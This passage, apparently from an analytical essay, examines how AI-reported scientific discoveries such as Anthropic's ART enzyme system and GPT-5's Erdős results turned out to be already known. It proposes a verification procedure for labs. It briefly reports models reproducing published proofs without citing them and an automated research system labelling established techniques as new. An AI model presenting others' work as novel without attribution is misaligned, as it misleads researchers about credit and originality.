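Neither system anticipates ART. On the public evidence, then, Anthropic's defence that it knew of no earlier publication holds up.

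### Why a search misses earlier work

Different groups often give the same thing different names, so a text search for one name can miss documents that use only another. Before 2002, biologists called the repeats now known as CRISPR by names such as TREPs, SRSRs, LCTRs and SPIDRs. The two bacterial reverse transcriptases in DRT3 are also called UG3 and UG8, from an older classification. Anthropic uses the name "ART", and the Copenhagen team uses "jumbotron".

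Other findings appear only in supplementary files. In 2020 Basem Al-Shayeb, Jillian Banfield and colleagues described 351 phage genomes of more than 200,000 letters each. At roughly one gene per thousand letters, those genomes contain at least 70,000 genes, far more than a paper can discuss. Surveys like this put most of their detail in supplementary spreadsheets, which ordinary literature searches handle badly. Somebody may have listed a strange repeat beside a phage enzyme in such a spreadsheet without mentioning it anywhere else.

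Many sequences also go into databases without comment. Annotation software would recognise the enzyme in ART as a reverse transcriptase, probably label the partner gene "hypothetical protein" and might well leave the array unlabelled. A literature search would then miss the record, even though it contained all of ART's DNA.

Some of what specialists know about odd systems stays within their field. They learn it from talks, shared data and conversations, and may consider it too incomplete to publish. Seth Shipman may have meant this kind of knowledge when he said that many people knew about "these systems".

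Experts in one field can also fail to recognise what is common knowledge in another. In 1994 the journal *Diabetes Care* published a "mathematical model" for finding the area under a patient's blood-sugar curve. The referees presumably knew a great deal about diabetes, but the model was the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in calculus courses.

In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that the system had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the results and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known materials that had looked new because the computer predictions assumed their atoms were arranged in a more orderly way than they are.

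### How often AI finds turn out to be known

The best-known false alarm involved the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that marks each one as solved or open. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI used thousands of GPT-5 queries to look for solutions to problems on the site. Mark Sellke, one of the researchers, wrote that they had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on 11 others.

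Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science work, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. But other mathematicians had already published the solutions. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

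Sellke accurately described the ten Erdős problems as "listed as open," but the small change to "previously unsolved" made the claim false for all ten. Anthropic's "first to notice" was a similar mistake. Anyone could settle the Erdős question by looking up the solutions, but Mestre's files are still private.

In January 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more systematic test. They ran a Gemini-based system on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and had human experts check the promising answers. They got meaningful results on 13 problems. Five seemed to be new solutions, and the answers to the other eight were already in the literature. The team warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without recognising it.

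Of the 13 apparently open problems on which the system made progress, 8 (about 62%) were not open. That rate doesn't transfer directly to biology, but the reason for it might. The problems an AI can solve are more likely than average to have been quietly solved already. ART was fairly easy to spot for anyone who looked in the right place, so Anthropic should have been more suspicious that others had already found it.

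Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science studied the same problem in written research proposals. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), they gave 50 AI-generated research documents to 13 experts and told them to assume the work was copied and look for the source. The experts found that 12 of the 50 (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed the matches. None of the 12 documents acknowledged its source, and automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching copied ideas.

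Their instruction to the experts is worth copying. A reviewer who asks whether a result looks new will often say yes after a short search, but one who believes a precedent exists will keep looking. Anthropic could have told a few dozen fresh agents that somebody had already published ART and asked them to find where. Some would have returned false matches, which people could have dismissed quickly.

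Models have been unreliable when they judge novelty directly. In 2025, Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested the AI Scientist, an automated research system from the Japanese company Sakana, and found that its keyword searches led it to label well-established techniques as new. A more careful system by Osama Mohammed Afzal and colleagues read related papers before judging novelty. On 182 submissions to a machine-learning conference, it agreed with human reviewers about novelty 75% of the time. Human reviewers often disagree with each other, so full agreement wasn't a realistic target.

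These systems relied on models much older than Mythos 5, and newer ones are better at searching. Even in the Erdős episode, GPT-5 did an impressive job of searching the literature, finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed. But better searching can't find a result that nobody has written down, or one that exists only in a private draft.

### A procedure, tried on ART

The six steps below would suit a lab that wants to announce a biological discovery from an AI system. The costs and chances are rough estimates.

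| Step | Cost | Could it have revealed Mestre's work before 23 September? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search by sequence as well as by text | A few hours to a day | No, unless the team had deposited notes with a genome |
| 2. Search theses and conference abstracts | A day or two | Only if the team had presented the repeats somewhere |
| 3. Ask specialists in confidence | One to two weeks | Probably |
| 4. Post a preprint before seeking publicity | Two to four weeks | Probably, if he read it |
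| 5. Claim only that the find was "not previously published" | Nothing | No, but his account would not have contradicted the claim |
| 6. Correct the claim publicly if earlier work appears | An hour or two | No, because this comes afterwards |

A researcher would use BLAST, a standard program, to search public databases for sequences similar to those of the enzyme, the partner protein and the repeats. This can find matches even when other researchers have given them different names. Matching records usually identify who deposited them and any paper that describes them. Agents could then search those papers and their supplements, including the spreadsheets, for the array.

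The search should include patents, which often contain long lists of sequences. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so most applications filed after March 2025 would still have been secret when Anthropic made its announcement.

A lab should search theses, conference abstracts and public summaries of research grants. Recul describes Mestre's earlier work as unpublished doctoral work, and libraries don't hold unfinished dissertations. Conference organisers publish books of abstracts, but nothing suggests that the array was in one. For ART, the main benefit of this search would have been a list of people who work on phage reverse transcriptases.

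**A lab should ask specialists before it announces a discovery.** Mestre would have been near the top of Anthropic's list because of his 2022 classification of bacterial reverse transcriptases. If Anthropic had written to the first author on each of the four or five most relevant papers, it would very likely have written to him.

Even if it had missed him, others might have helped. If each specialist had a 20% chance of both having seen the array and being willing to say so, one reader, such as Zhang, would catch the problem 20% of the time, five readers 67% of the time, and ten readers 89%. This calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because specialists talk to each other and so their knowledge isn't independent. But if Shipman meant the whole system when he said that many people knew about it, 20% is too low.

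The lab can ask a fairly narrow question, such as "Have you seen repeated non-coding DNA beside reverse transcriptases in large phages?" This reveals the general idea but not the virus, the partner gene or the RNA evidence. A specialist who answers yes can then sign a confidentiality agreement before either side says more.

**A lab should post its preprint before announcing the discovery.** Anthropic released its preprint with the announcement. The New York Times published Mestre's account within four days, so he could evidently recognise the overlap quickly. If the paper had been on bioRxiv for two to four weeks before the announcement, he would have had time to write to the authors instead of a newspaper.

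He might not have read the preprint in time. A preprint posted without an announcement gets far fewer readers than an announcement that mentions CRISPR, though specialists commonly set up alerts for new papers on their subject. Reporters also watch bioRxiv and would probably notice a paper by Anthropic on a new enzyme system. The company could have declined to comment until the waiting period ended, since its priority would already have been safe.

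A lab should word its claim carefully. A safer version of Anthropic's "first to notice" sentence would be "We found no previous publication that describes this combination." 张 used another cautious wording in Chinese, describing ART as an enzyme system that had not been "fully characterised" before. That description remains true even if many researchers had already seen the system, and it also describes Anthropic's own state of knowledge.

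Anthropic could also have stated what it searched. Medical researchers who review the evidence on a treatment already do this. Many of their journals use a reporting standard called PRISMA, under which authors should give the full search strategy for every database so that others can repeat it. For ART, the equivalent would be the session transcripts from the agent's literature search. If they showed that the agent had searched only for "CRISPR-like array" and "reverse transcriptase", another biologist could quickly try other phrases.

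**Corrections should be public.** Weil deleted a false statement, but readers who had seen the original post could easily have missed the correction. A dated note beside the old wording would have been better. For ART, a two-sentence note could mention the Copenhagen group's account without conceding anything about the user chats. Anthropic could easily have added one when it reorganised the web page in October.

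Together the steps would take about a month, most of it waiting. That is much longer than the 21.5-hour search but much shorter than the laboratory work and writing. Nothing about ART was urgent, since the enzyme's function was unknown and no patient was waiting for it.

Only the few finds that a company wants to publicise need the whole procedure, because sending ten emails about every report from every search would be unreasonable. For the rest, a searchable list that includes the sequences and is labelled "not checked for novelty" would be enough, and other biologists might find it useful.

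### Rivals, unpublished work and user chats

The most practical objection is that asking rivals reveals the discovery to them. A specialist who gets an email about repeats beside phage enzymes may check their own data and have a preprint ready within days, so Anthropic could lose priority by trying to be fair.

The company can reduce this risk by finishing its preprint before it asks anyone, so that it can post the paper within hours if a reply seems suspicious. It can also ask after posting the paper but before publicizing it, which removes nearly all of the risk. The paper may then need a second version, but this is routine on bioRxiv, which keeps the earlier version available.

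A rival may be more worried than the company about disclosing work. If Anthropic had asked Mestre what he knew, he would have had to decide whether to tell a large company with its own laboratory about the main subject of his dissertation. A doctoral student might reasonably say nothing. It would be better for someone neutral, such as a journal editor or a retired specialist, to receive both accounts and report only whether they overlap.

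A cryptographic technique called private set intersection is a more exact version of this. It lets two parties learn which items appear on both of their lists without showing each other the rest. Anthropic and a specialist could compare the gene families they were studying, and if nothing matched, neither would learn what the other was working on. They would have to agree to keep the lists short, because otherwise one side could enter all 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters and learn everything the other was studying. This is far too elaborate when one email to one biologist would do, but it could make sense if AI companies begin to produce hundreds of candidate systems.

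A company also can't search unpublished work, so no procedure would let it say with confidence that nobody had seen something before. That is a good reason to claim less, and it limits what anyone can fairly demand of Anthropic. If Anthropic had asked ten specialists, heard of no earlier finding and said only that the system was unpublished, Mestre would have had little to complain about except the word "autonomous" and his worry about the chats.

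Searching users' chats would be a tempting shortcut. Anthropic stores conversations from a vast number of users, many of them scientists, and a search for phage reverse transcriptases might have found the Copenhagen drafts in seconds. No other check was likely to find the work unless someone in Copenhagen answered an email or read a preprint.

Searching user chats before each announcement would be a serious breach of privacy, and it would produce the situation Mestre feared. Anthropic's defence relies partly on its biologists having no access to those chats. If they could search them, they would learn what their competitors had found, and nobody could confidently call Claude's later finds independent. Even an automatic check that returned only yes or no would reveal that a customer was working on the same thing, and the company might then hurry to publish.

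An opt-in register would avoid most of this. Researchers could deposit a short description of an unpublished finding with an independent body, and companies would submit their findings to the same body before announcing them. If two entries matched, the body would contact the researcher first. The register would work only for people who knew about it and trusted whoever ran it, and in 2025 Mestre would have had little reason to sign up.

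### What the labs have promised

OpenAI has been fairly open about this problem since the Erdős episode. In November 2025 it published *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies by its staff and outside scientists. In one of them, the model supplied a proof without mentioning that the proof was already in the literature. Including this failure was useful because a scientist who reads about it will know to ask the model for its sources.

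In 2026, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed giving AI results in mathematics two separate ratings, one for how much the AI did alone and one for how significant the result is. They also suggested a "human-AI interaction card" that records the important prompts and replies. Separate ratings would help with ART, which could score quite high for autonomy in the search but low, for now, for significance. Anthropic would then not have to convey both in its headline.

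Anthropic has contributed mainly by example. It shared its prompts and data for the protein designs and described the search for ART in unusual detail. Those are good habits, but they help people check a claim only after it has been announced.

OpenAI's October 2026 plan for raw manuscripts and outside "shepherds", *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also deals mostly with what happens after a result exists. "Raw" accurately describes a proof that few people have read. But the plan leaves academics to do much of the work of finding and properly crediting earlier results, while the company gets the attention on the first day.

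Calling a manuscript raw also doesn't address the Fields medallists' September complaint about hasty announcements if the lab still publicizes it as finished. By the time a shepherd's group finds that someone else had the idea first, most readers will have stopped following the story.

OpenAI could publish the manuscript of a proof immediately and hold back the publicity for a few weeks while a committee looks for precedents. The same order would have suited ART. A long delay in publishing would harm people who could use the proof at once, and OpenAI could fairly argue that keeping important proofs secret would anger mathematicians more than early publicity does.

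Shepherds could also start earlier. Anthropic could have paid a specialist in phage enzymes to spend the first half of September asking colleagues what they knew, and let the specialist keep their answers confidential, even from the company. The specialist would have had to tell Anthropic only about a match with another team's work, and only if that team agreed.
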